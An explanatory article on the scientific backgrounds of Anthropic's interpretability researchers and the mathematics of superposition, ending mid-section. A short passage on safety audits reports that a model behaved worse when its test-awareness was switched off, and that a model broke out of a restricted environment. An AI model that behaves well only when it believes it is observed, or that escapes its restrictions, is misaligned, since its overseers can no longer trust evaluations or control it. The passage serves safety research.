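# Physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists on mechanistic interpretability teams

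## What do these teams study, and how can a researcher's background be traced in the results?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedures that trained neural networks use to compute their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that depends on numerical settings called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. No person writes the resulting procedure, and no one can read it from the weights by eye.

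The best-known mechanistic interpretability group is at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The group includes machine-learning engineers and people who trained as physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. It is hard to say how much this mix of backgrounds has shaped its results.

### Neurons, features and circuits

The neuron is the smallest working part of a network. It takes numbers from earlier in the network, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function turns negative totals into zero. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each piece of input, and one can picture that list as a point in a space with 512 dimensions, one for each neuron.

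A neuron is hard to interpret when it responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a very small language model with 512 neurons and only one layer of the transformer design that most language models use. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text, so its firing alone did not show which of the four was in the input.

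Each of the four is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons, some strongly active and some barely, that grows stronger as the feature becomes more pronounced. The definition is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of "feature" and did not commit to any of them.

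The leading explanation for why a network would mix citations with Korean is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more at nearly right angles. A network can use the extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions. These features interfere, since each active feature makes several others appear slightly active too. Interference causes fewer problems when features are rare, because two that interfere seldom occur together. Few passages, for example, contain both Korean and an HTTP request. Elhage and colleagues showed that very small artificial networks do learn to store features this way.

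A neuron can become polysemantic without superposition, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. In their example, a neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features, which never occur together, each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the lower penalty, so the neuron ends up firing for two features.

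Dictionary learning is a way of undoing the mixture. The researcher looks for a large set of directions such that every list of activations is close to a sum of just a few of them:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a feature's direction, each f is that feature's strength on this input, and b is a constant offset. Almost all the f's must be zero. The run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 directions for 512 neurons. Recovering 4,096 unknowns from 512 numbers is usually impossible, and it can be done here only because so few of the unknowns are nonzero. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies such problems. The team used an approximate method that takes little computation, a sparse autoencoder, which is a small network trained to rebuild the activations from a few active units.

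A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. For example, a small circuit can compute the absolute value of a number. One neuron outputs the number if it is positive, another outputs the number with its sign flipped if it is negative, and the two outputs are added. Elhage and colleagues found that networks can run circuits for this task even while the features involved are in superposition. Researchers in the field hope that larger computations in language models can be broken down in a similar way, though into many more parts.

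### The daily work and the sciences it resembles

Much of the work is engineering. The mathematics of a sparse autoencoder is fairly simple, according to *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among Anthropic researchers. The harder part is working out how to spread an autoencoder over many GPUs, the chips used to train networks, once it is too large for one. Autoencoders quickly reach that size. Bricken and colleagues estimated that one with 100 directions per neuron, applied to a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion adjustable numbers and might cost more to train than the language model under study. They concluded that much of the research programme would now depend on solving a problem of engineering and scale.

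Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability* describes the engineering work: keeping training jobs stable across thousands of chips, collecting and shuffling petabytes of activations, and running language models on customised software that lets researchers alter activations partway through a computation. Engineers also build the interfaces people use to inspect features. A dictionary of 4,096 directions has no labels, so someone has to read the texts that activate each direction to work out what it represents.

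Scientists and engineers on Anthropic's interpretability team have overlapping duties, which makes their backgrounds harder to trace in the results. An earlier posting for *Research Scientist, Interpretability* rejects any boundary between engineering and research and lists four duties, which range from developing methods to building infrastructure. An earlier posting for *Research Engineer, Interpretability* lists the same four in a different order. The later engineering post is more specialised and requires no research experience, so the two roles seem to have drifted apart, but a later *Research Scientist, Interpretability* posting still expects every member of the team to write code and interpret results. Brian Chen's work on *Towards Monosemanticity* shows how little a job title might reveal. Chen built the interface for exploring features, ran the experiments that led the team to give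 up on training models to have clean neurons from the start, and produced the one-neuron calculation above.

The comparisons with older sciences come largely from the researchers themselves. Anthropic's job advertisement for a scientist likens the work to "biology" or "neuroscience" done with microscopes that the team builds, and also to reverse engineering a computer program. Anthropic's information sheet for the public, *Unlocking AI understanding*, opens with an analogy to the brain. In 2020, Chris Olah, now the team's research lead, and several co-authors presented interpretability as a natural science akin to biology and chemistry, in an article that Dynamically Typed's *Distill* summarised.

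Some of the similarities are substantial. Like interpretability researchers, neuroscientists show a system many stimuli, record from its units and ask what each unit responds to. They have also argued for decades over whether single cells or patterns across many cells carry the information. Mathematicians will recognise the question of how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a space. Physicists will recognise the habit of studying a stripped-down system for its own sake, and also some of what Elhage and colleagues found by doing so. Their system switched sharply between ways of storing features, which they called phase changes, and its loss dropped suddenly during training, which reminded them of energy levels.

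None of this shows that the work required physicists or neuroscientists, since researchers can make good use of a comparison with a field they haven't trained in. Olah wrote in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that he knew little about neuroscience, then explained at length how much easier his own job was than a neuroscientist's. For instance, someone studying an artificial network can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like.

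### Three claims about a background

The claim that neuroscience gave interpretability its dictionary learning could mean that the idea came from neuroscience, that a person trained in neuroscience did the work, or that the work needed that training, so that a team without it would have failed or taken much longer. People easily confuse these claims, and the evidence for each is different.

Citations are natural but imperfect evidence of where an idea came from. Elhage and colleagues discuss both compressed sensing and theories of neural coding, and they list early work by the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen among the classic algorithms. But they note that the same problem is called "sparse coding" mostly in neuroscience, "dictionary learning" in computer science and "sparse frame design" in mathematics. A researcher could therefore have met it in any of the three fields. After publication,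 readers pointed the team to further connections with earlier work, and the team added them to the paper while admitting that it did not understand that work deeply. Because the research was already finished, those references show a similarity to the earlier work rather than its influence.

To connect a researcher's background to a result, one has to compare the paper's contribution statement, which lists what each author did, with the author's biography. According to a note attached to *Toy Models of Superposition*, Adam Jermyn was previously a research fellow at the Flatiron Institute's Center for Computational Astrophysics. A year later, the contribution statement of *Towards Monosemanticity* lists Jermyn as one of two people who wrote the rubric for judging whether a feature makes sense, the person who scored a random sample of features by hand, and one of three who drafted the paper.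 A former astrophysicist therefore did important work on dictionary learning, but it is unclear whether astrophysics helped, since scoring features against a rubric does not seem to require it.

A team's own documents cannot settle whether a result needed physicists, because that depends on what would have happened without them. The best available evidence is comparison with other groups and with earlier work by people of different training. If a group without physicists reached the same result independently, the result did not need physicists. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI all reproduced parts of *Toy Models of Superposition*, but they worked from an early draft. Their success shows that others could repeat the experiments once they had the description, and tells us very little about who could have thought of them. Parallel work is more informative. Bricken and colleagues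 credit Lee Sharkey and co-workers, then at the company Conjecture, with concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was treating dictionary learning as one option among several. However, that work was partly a response to the earlier Anthropic paper, so it is not a fully independent test.

### How far to trust a contribution statement

Contribution statements are still the best record of who did what. The research group U-CHASS (2026) analysed statements from hundreds of thousands of articles and argues that authorship is a poor guide to how scientists divide their work. For example, Tom Henighan led the *Towards Monosemanticity* project but is listed 23rd of 24 authors. Many journals have authors choose from CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles such as conceptualisation and data analysis. Anthropic's authors instead describe their contributions in prose, which gives much more detail,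 such as who suggested an experiment and who ran it. Prose is harder to compare across papers than a checklist, though Assraf and Fire (2025), in *Behind the Byline*, built a system to sort it into the 14 roles.

For a study published in 2017, Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler examined more than 12,000 articles and surveyed over 6,000 researchers. Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* reports their finding that contribution statements identify types of work but give little sign of how much effort each person put in or how much a given contribution mattered to the outcome. Bricken and colleagues, unusually, acknowledge this difficulty in their own statement, where they write that the other authors find it hard to convey how much work Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton put into refining the algorithms.

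Authors are also reporting on themselves and their colleagues, and the form they fill in affects their answers. *Author contributions to ecological publications* describes how editors at a medical journal looked for "honorary" authors, people whose reported work fell short of the accepted criteria for authorship. On one style of form, 63 per cent of authors counted as honorary, compared with 19 per cent on a checklist that made the criteria plain. Anthropic's statements don't have to meet such criteria, but they are still a team's own account of itself, which colleagues presumably had to accept.

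Conversations are the least documented part of this research, although they are where one would most expect a physicist's or a neuroscientist's habits of thought to have an effect. Elhage and colleagues write in their contribution statement that the theory in their paper grew out of conversations between all the authors, and they name 13 of the 16 as especially involved, so nobody can divide the theory up by discipline afterwards. Conversations with outsiders leave even less of a record. The statement credits two authors, Nicholas Schiefer and Dawn Drain, with clarifying the link to compressed sensing. The acknowledgments thank Piotr Indyk, who co-authored a theorem used in the paper's appendix, for discussing the results and how they might connect to his field. It is unclear how much of the clarifying happened in that discussion. Similarly, *Towards Monosemanticity* mentions Olshausen only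 in a list of people thanked for detailed comments.

Occasionally a statement gives some indication of what would have happened without a particular contributor. Elhage and colleagues record that Jared Kaplan and Martin Wattenberg independently noticed that the simplest case worth studying was two features sharing one dimension. If either had been absent, the team would very probably still have had the idea.

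## Who joined Anthropic's interpretability team from other fields, and why did it want them?

Anthropic's interpretability team grew out of Chris Olah's earlier research on the insides of neural networks, first at Google and then at OpenAI. Dario Amodei recounts this history in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and co-founded the company with Olah, and he admits that personal experience colours his account.

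In those years researchers mostly examined vision models, which classify images. They found single neurons that responded to recognisable objects and worked out how some of those neurons fed into others. A neuron that responded to cars, for example, drew on neurons that responded to wheels, and gave weight to wheels that appeared underneath. The OpenAI group published much of this work in a series of articles called the Circuits thread. Anthropic still named that series among the sources of its interpretability team's ideas in a 2024 job advertisement, *Team Manager, Interpretability*.

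After leaving OpenAI to start Anthropic, Olah and Amodei turned to language models. In 2021 they and their new team developed some basic mathematics for describing these models and built software for looking inside them. They soon found mechanisms that copied earlier text and continued patterns. But superposition made most neurons hard to interpret, and Amodei writes that this blocked progress for a while.

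The team studied superposition in very small networks in 2022 and applied dictionary learning to a one-layer language model in 2023. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), it studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found more than 30 million features. *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, both from 2025, traced the connections between features.

By 2024 the team had three subteams. Anthropic thought the research, engineering, project management and people management each one needed were too much for one person to lead, so it paired technical leads with managers. More specialised groups followed, including one that traces circuits and a "model psych" team that studies traits such as personality, emotional reactions and awareness of being tested. The team also runs a project on interpretable model designs with the people who carry out Claude's initial training.

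### Six scientists and their earlier careers

The table lists six people who trained in other sciences and then worked on interpretability at Anthropic. Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, took part in the early research on superposition.

| Person | Training | Work before Anthropic | Joined | Interpretability papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | PhD in physics, Harvard | Academic physics; language models at OpenAI | Co-founder | *Toy Models of Superposition* |
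| Tom Henighan | PhD in physics, Stanford | Machine-learning engineering; research at OpenAI | January 2021 | *Towards Monosemanticity*, *Scaling Monosemanticity* |
| Adam Jermyn | Physics degree, Caltech; PhD in astronomy, Cambridge | Astrophysics; independent AI safety research | By 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* |
| Joshua Batson | PhD in mathematics, MIT | Computational biology | By 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity*, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* |
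| Trenton Bricken | PhD in systems biology, Harvard | Doctoral research | By 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity*, *Scaling Monosemanticity* |
| Jack Lindsey | PhD in computational neuroscience, Columbia | Doctoral research; industry and laboratory projects | About 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity*, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* |

All three physicists had worked on AI before they studied interpretability at Anthropic. Kaplan spent 15 years as a theoretical physicist and had a doctorate on holography, a topic in high-energy physics. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, Kaplan then played an important part at OpenAI in building GPT-3, a language model, and Codex, a model that writes software.

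Henighan took a more practical route. The Org's *Tom Henighan* describes doctoral research on phonon spectroscopy, which measures how the atoms in a solid vibrate, followed by a job as an AI engineer at Beehive AI. He joined OpenAI's safety team in July 2019 and studied scaling laws, which predict how a model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. On his personal web page, *Tom Henighan*, he writes that he was one of Anthropic's first employees and helped build and manage the systems the company uses to train its models. Henighan therefore brought both physics training and several years of machine-learning engineering to leading *Towards Monosemanticity*, and the engineering may well have been more useful.

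Jermyn came from a more distant field, astrophysics. The Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D* lists work on convection in stars and on software for modelling how stars evolve, at the Flatiron Institute from 2019 to 2022. He had also published on biophysics, materials and machine learning. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD*, these subjects were linked by his interest in scaling relations and in how interactions produce complexity in otherwise simple systems. That interest seems well suited to toy models of neural networks. After his fellowship at Flatiron, he worked as an independent researcher on interpretability and AI safety, so he had already changed fields when Anthropic hired him.

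Batson is the group's mathematician by training, but he spent seven years in biology before he took charge of Anthropic's work on circuits. A host at Stanford, introducing Batson's talk *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, mentioned work on genomics and computational microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute. He did his biology at a computer. Batson told the podcast What's Your Problem?, in *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), that colleagues sent him back to his desk after he left bacteria in a fridge for two weeks.

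Lindsey is the only one of the six with a doctorate in neuroscience, and his research for it was computational. In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), he jokingly calls computational neuroscience "the fake neuroscience". Other people record the activity of an animal's neurons while it performs or learns a task, and the computational neuroscientist models the recordings to work out what the network is doing. Lindsey was particularly interested in learning, and in how changes in the strength of connections between neurons affect behaviour. His web page lists an undergraduate degree in mathematics and computer science, and work at Cerebras Systems on making deep-learning hardware run more efficiently.

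Bricken is harder to classify, and "close to neuroscience" is about as precise as one can be. *Trenton Bricken*, a profile on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, gives his doctoral subject as systems biology. But as an undergraduate at Duke University he designed his own major in biological and artificial intelligence, so he was interested in comparing brains and machines well before he joined Anthropic. Harvard's *Trenton Bricken* shows him moving from a doctoral programme in biology to the Kreiman Lab and then to Anthropic.

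Anthropic later hired at least one more former neuroscientist, Dan Mossing. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he prefers simple, practical methods that make models safer. Other important members worked in software. For example, Emmanuel Ameisen, who discussed both circuits papers in TWIML AI's *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*, is a research engineer.

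### Why hire from other sciences?

The simplest explanation is that almost no one had worked in interpretability, so a team that wanted experienced researchers had to recruit them from other fields, whether or not it valued physics in particular. In 2023 Olah encouraged people with no experience in the area to apply, telling them that most of the team had come from other careers. He listed physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualisation and software engineering. Software engineering is on the list because "other" meant other than interpretability, a field so young that very few people could have had a career in it. In a job posting from about the same time, Anthropic warned scientists that the first textbook was years away.

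Personal connections probably mattered too. Three of Anthropic's seven founders have doctorates in physics. Kaplan and Henighan had both worked at OpenAI and joined Anthropic when it started, so they did not need an advertisement asking for physicists.

Anthropic also gives a reason of principle. It says in its job advertisements that it regards AI research as an empirical science, with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. On this view, researchers learn about a model largely by experimenting on it, so someone who has spent years designing experiments on cells or stars already has the right habits. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from a standard passage about the whole company, which Anthropic prints in advertisements for scientists, engineers and managers, so it is weak evidence of what the interpretability team in particular wanted.

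In the 2023 posting, Anthropic described its staff as having experience in machine learning, physics, policy, business and product. When it advertised for an interpretability manager in 2024, it used nearly the same list but added neuroscience, apparently because someone thought the field was worth mentioning to candidates for that job.

Batson has explained in more detail why the work suits people with experience of biology. Asked on What's Your Problem? why the team had put "biology" in the title of a paper, he said that the work feels like biology. A biologist starts with a complicated organism that evolution has produced, and removes part of a virus to see whether it can still infect a cell, or makes part of a cell glow to see when it becomes active. Batson's team does much the same with a language model, and rarely gets a neat mathematical answer. He also pointed to redundancy, since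 a model will often still do its job after parts of it are removed at random, much as some people live fairly normal lives with large parts of the brain missing.

Batson, a mathematician, said that the work felt like the biology of language models rather than their mathematics or physics. If he is right, a physicist or mathematician on the team would be useful mainly for general scientific skill, and less for knowing particular theorems.

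By August 2026 he was asking mathematicians for more specific help. In the abstract of his talk *Interpretability*, published by the Mathematical Sciences Institutes, Batson (2026) compares a network before training to a physical system, which researchers can describe with field theory and random matrices. He likens a trained network to a living thing, full of accidents from its history. His team has found many structures inside trained models but has no strong theory of why training produces them, so he offered the audience open problems to attack with mathematics and toy models. The two positions are compatible, since researchers can need biological habits to find a structure and mathematics to explain where it came from. But the talk was an invitation to outside researchers, and it shows that the field still lacked a strong theory of how these structures arise in 2026, five years after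 the first physicists arrived.

Amodei urges scientists in other fields, especially neuroscientists, to consider interpretability because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains, and because some of the findings may be useful in neuroscience. These reasons explain why a neuroscientist might want the job, but not what the team would gain by hiring one.

Lindsey's account is similar. He left neuroscience because it was "way too hard." A researcher can record only some of an animal's neurons, for a limited time, and must first persuade the animal to do the task. Language models don't have these problems. When the interviewer, his father, asked how research on brains qualified him to understand a language model, Lindsey replied that he was not sure it did, but suggested that a way of thinking carries over. Neuroscientists spend a lot of time asking how large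 numbers of simple units can together control a movement or make a decision, and researchers can ask the same about how a model does arithmetic or recalls a fact.

That is a modest claim, and he had little reason to understate the value of his own training. He also pointed out that researchers have complete access to a model's neurons but still do not really understand what happens inside it. Recording neurons is therefore not the only obstacle.

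On his personal website, Jermyn describes himself as a physicist who works on AI safety because he expects advanced AI to transform the world soon and wants that to go well. Some physicists may have moved to interpretability simply because they became worried about AI.

### What Anthropic asks for in 2026

In both 2023 and 2026, Anthropic wanted research scientists with a strong record of scientific research "in any field", some previous work on interpretability, and familiarity with the programming language Python. The minimum formal education is a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience, so applicants do not need a doctorate.

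A physicist can therefore still apply, but one who has only done physics does not fit the description. Jermyn's year or so of independent research was the sort of preparation that Anthropic now looks for. Olah told applicants in 2023 that replicating a published result would count, and Amodei notes that people can study many parts of interpretability without much computing power. Anthropic also offers a more formal route through its Fellows Program, which covers AI safety generally and gives technically talented people four months of funding and mentorship, regardless of their previous experience.

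Engineers can join without interpretability experience. In a March 2026 job advertisement, Anthropic asked instead for at least five to ten years of experience building software. It said it was hiring engineers because engineering and infrastructure had become a bottleneck as the research matured. By August 2026, Anthropic was also hiring for a new infrastructure effort within the team, to give researchers secure access to its most advanced models.

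Anthropic has continued to recruit scientists as well as engineers. The postings that gave these requirements offered both the same salary range, $315,000 to $560,000. A July 2026 listing for scientists offered a higher range, $350,000 to $850,000, and still included the words "in any field".

The clearest change is in what Anthropic wants from managers. In 2024 it asked for two years of experience managing people, and either experience with the team's research or a willingness to learn about it. Technical experience was a bonus. In *Research Manager, Interpretability*, a 2026 notice inviting expressions of interest, Anthropic asks for a background in machine learning, AI or a related technical field, and a record of leading highly technical teams. The notice omits the earlier line about an interdisciplinary team with experience in physics and neuroscience.

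Growth in the team and changes in its work are a more likely explanation for this than a loss of interest in other sciences, for which the evidence is weak. Anthropic had no manager's job open at the time, and it had rewritten its standard description of the company, which now mentions researchers, engineers, policy experts and business leaders and no longer names any science. The comparison with physics and biology is still there. Lindsey guessed in April 2026 that Anthropic as a whole had become about ten times larger in his two years there, and a large organisation can have more specialised jobs than a small one. There is also now a pool of people with interpretability experience, which hardly existed in 2021.

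The work has also become more urgent because Anthropic now uses interpretability in safety audits of new models before release, and these audits have deadlines. Lindsey's team looks for signs that a model is treating a scenario as a test without saying so. Lindsey says that when researchers turned off the neurons representing this awareness in one earlier model, it behaved badly more often, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising that the situation was artificial.

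These audits require knowledge that physics, mathematics and neuroscience don't supply. Lindsey said that one of the harder parts of his job had become learning enough about computer security to understand what a new model had done when it broke out of a restricted environment. Someone who has spent ten years writing operating systems has a head start there that a neuroscientist lacks.

Some of the scientists now do this kind of work full time. Bricken, who joined to study features, is now on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. According to The Transmitter, he is working on ways for Claude to audit models and detect misalignment automatically.

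## What did physicists and mathematicians contribute to the theory of superposition?

Physicists contributed less to *Toy Models of Superposition* than its vocabulary suggests, according to the paper's contribution statement. One of them supplied a useful step in the theory, but much of the other physics consists of comparisons, and people outside Anthropic later did most of the harder mathematics. Superposition is still the part of the team's research that looks most like physics and mathematics. The paper contains phase diagrams, polyhedra and a theorem, and several of its authors trained as physicists.

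### The toy model

Chris Olah suggested the model and Nelson Elhage ran the first experiments. The network is tiny, and the researchers know its features because they invent them. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is active with probability p and then takes a random value between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. When p is small, most of the numbers are zero, so the input is sparse.

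The network squeezes the n numbers into a smaller number, m, and then tries to recover the originals:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i in the m-dimensional space. The network reads features back with the same directions, since multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of them. The b is an adjustable offset for each feature, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the average over many inputs of

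Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

I_i is the importance of feature i, meaning how heavily an error on that feature counts.

Without the ReLU, the best network is known to give the m most important features a dimension each and drop the rest, and storing an extra feature never improves its performance. With the ReLU, the network does the same when features are always active. As features become rarer, it starts to store more of them than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with two dimensions stored five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, by arranging them as a regular pentagon.

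### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows why it matters that features are rare. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard computer scientist with a doctorate in mathematics, introduced the method of choosing a few natural weight settings and calculating the exact loss for each.

In a small example, a model has to reconstruct two features from one dimension, with no offset. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance r, where r is at most 1. The model can drop the second feature by setting W = [1, 0]. It then reconstructs the first perfectly and always returns zero for the second. The second feature is active with probability p, and the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the loss is rp/3.

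The other option is to store the features as opposites, with W = [1, −1]. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right, because the sign of h identifies the active feature. If both are active, they partly cancel. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers is 1/6 on average, and both features are active with probability p², so the loss is p²(1 + r)/6.

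Storing both is therefore better when p²(1 + r)/6 is less than rp/3, which simplifies to

p < 2r/(1 + r)

If the second feature is half as important as the first, storing both gives a lower loss than dropping the second when p is below 2/3. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0025 with both stored and 0.0167 with the second dropped. At p = 0.8, storing both gives the higher loss, 0.16 compared with 0.133. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, storing both gives a lower loss only when p is below about 0.18. The loss from dropping a feature is proportional to p and the loss from interference is proportional to p², so interference shrinks much faster as features become rare.

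At the threshold, the better of the two settings jumps from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Physicists call this kind of crossing a first-order phase transition. Elhage and colleagues use the looser term "phase change" for any discontinuous change, because a phase transition strictly requires an infinitely large system. Olah tested the prediction by training networks with the second feature's importance set between 0.1 and 10 and the features active on anywhere from every input to one in a hundred. The trained networks fell into the expected regions, whose borders were mostly sharp.

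The exact threshold depends on the features' values. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work the same example with features that are either on or off. Two active features then cancel completely, and the threshold for equally important features drops from 1 to 1/2. They also show that without the ReLU, the best linear readout of h leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

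Tom McGrath of DeepMind improved on Wattenberg's method by calculating the loss for every pair of weights. He treated feature values of zero as a spike of probability and replaced the ReLU by integrating only over the region where its input is positive. He found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When both features are important and often active, the best weights are both about 1/√2, and the network outputs half the sum of the two features as its estimate of each.

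For equally important features, the blurred solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4 and opposites have a loss of p²/3, so the blurred solution has the lower loss once p is above 4/7. Comparing only the two obvious options therefore gives the right answer for rare features but not for common ones. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes move smoothly from one form to another, which explains a blurry patch in the published phase diagram.

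### The step a physicist supplied

The two-feature calculation does not extend easily to hundreds of features, because too many combinations can be active together. Jared Kaplan's contribution was to group the terms of the loss by the number of active features:

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + … + pⁿ Lₙ

L₀ is the loss when no features are active, L₁ sums the losses when exactly one feature is active, and so on. If features are rare enough, the first two terms dominate. L₀ only penalises positive offsets, so L₁ matters most. In the two-feature example, storing the features in opposite directions makes both L₀ and L₁ zero, so the loss contains only a p² term.

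L₁ also shows which arrangements are good, because some interference is harmless. If two features' directions overlap negatively, the ReLU alone removes the false signal. If the overlap is positive but small, a negative offset can remove the false signal, but it also weakens true ones. The network therefore does best when its directions spread out and point away from one another.

This step resembles how physicists treat a thin gas, first as single particles and then as colliding pairs, and Kaplan may have had that approach in mind. But the step is a binomial expansion with the small terms dropped, which a mathematician or statistician would also have known how to do.

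Four other authors have physics doctorates. Conversations with Tom Henighan, Robert Lasenby, Sam McCandlish and others shaped the theory, and Dario Amodei helped develop the paper's argument about AI safety. None of the four is credited with a specific step in the theory.

### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage then noticed something odd in larger networks. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, he plotted the number of dimensions per stored feature as the features became rarer. The curve stuck at 1 and again at 1/2, instead of falling steadily. Olah introduced a measure that gives each feature its own share of a dimension:

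D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. The numerator is large if the network represents feature i strongly. The denominator adds up the squared overlap of every feature, including i itself, with Ŵ_i. For two opposite features of length 1, D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For three features of length 1 at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each pair overlaps by −1/2, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

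Elhage and Nicholas Schiefer investigated the shapes behind the other values and found tetrahedra at 3/4, pentagons at 2/5, and square antiprisms (cubes with one face twisted) at 3/8.

The shares D_i seemed to add up to m whenever the features packed together efficiently. Fred Zhang, then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, explained why, using a quantity from numerical linear algebra called the leverage score. A feature's leverage score is the largest value that (W_i · u)² / Σ_j (W_j · u)² can take over all directions u. Leverage scores always add up to the number of independent dimensions in use, which is at most m. D_i is the same fraction with u fixed at the feature's own direction, so it cannot be larger than the leverage score, and the D's cannot add up to more than m. If the features are evenly spread, the feature's own direction gives the largest value,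 so D_i equals the leverage score.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, analysed a variant of the model in work that Adam Jermyn co-wrote before he joined Anthropic. Shi and colleagues show that the "capacity" measure in this work is algebraically the same as D_i. In this variant, features of middling importance share dimensions only if the average of x⁴, divided by the square of the average of x², is above 3, the value for a bell curve, where x is the feature's value. A feature that is active with probability p, and ranges evenly between −1 and 1 when active, has a ratio of 9/(5p), so it meets this condition when p is below 0.6. The condition is more precise than "sparse enough", but it is specific to that model.

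### Physics as comparison

The paper's most useful comparison is to the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how electrons confined to a sphere would arrange themselves as they repel one another. Minimising L₁ becomes a similar problem of placing points on a sphere if every stored feature has length 1, all features are equally important, the offsets are zero and only one feature is active at a time.

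The comparison with Thomson's problem helped Elhage and colleagues recognise the shapes, since few people would expect a square antiprism unless they had seen it as a solution to that problem. The comparison was a less accurate guide for five points in three dimensions. The known solution is two pyramids joined at a triangular base, which would average 3/5 of a dimension per feature, but the plots showed features with 2/3 and 1/2 of a dimension. Geometry alone explains this, because the shape splits into a triangle and a pair of opposite points at right angles to it.

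Elhage and colleagues say that their curve "very vaguely resembles" the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which the electrical resistance of a thin layer of electrons stays at particular values, corresponding to simple fractions, while a magnetic field changes. They also remark that superposition has many phases, as ice does. They derive nothing from either comparison.

The "energy level" jumps are a real finding, described with a term from physics. The loss dropped suddenly when features jumped between different fractions of a dimension and swapped places. Elhage, who is not one of the paper's physicists, discovered this with Schiefer and Olah. McGrath suggested an explanation from his exact solution, in which the loss sometimes has two separate low points, so a network could hop from one to the other.

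Mathematicians gave a fuller explanation. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) applied singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study statistical models whose parameters are not uniquely determined by the data. Four of the five authors were at the University of Melbourne's School of Mathematics and Statistics. The team assumed that exactly one feature is active in each input, derived a formula for the loss, and proved that in two dimensions regular polygons with four to eight corners are points where the loss is flat.

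They also calculated a measure of complexity, λ, for the main polygons. With six features, a pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7, and a hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. The difference in λ is 1.5 because storing the sixth feature pins down three more parameters, and each counts for a half. For N training examples, the theory favours the arrangement with the lowest value of roughly

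N × loss + λ log N

With little data, the simpler pentagon can win. As N grows, the first term outpaces the second and the hexagon takes over.

The formula describes which weights are most probable given the data, in the Bayesian sense, and ordinary training is a different process. Chen and colleagues found that training passed through the same polygons, with each drop in loss matched by a rise in estimated complexity, but the connection between the two processes is still a hypothesis. They call the quantity minimised "free energy", a term from statistical physics, and Lakkapragada (2025), of Yale's statistics department, describes the whole theory as physics-inspired. The ideas from physics had already been developed into mathematics before anyone applied them to superposition.

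### A physicist leads: memorisation

The 2022 experiments gave the network an endless supply of new inputs. Henighan, a physicist, led a study of what happens when the data are limited, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023). The study used 10,000 features, each active in one of every thousand inputs, and usually represented them in two dimensions.

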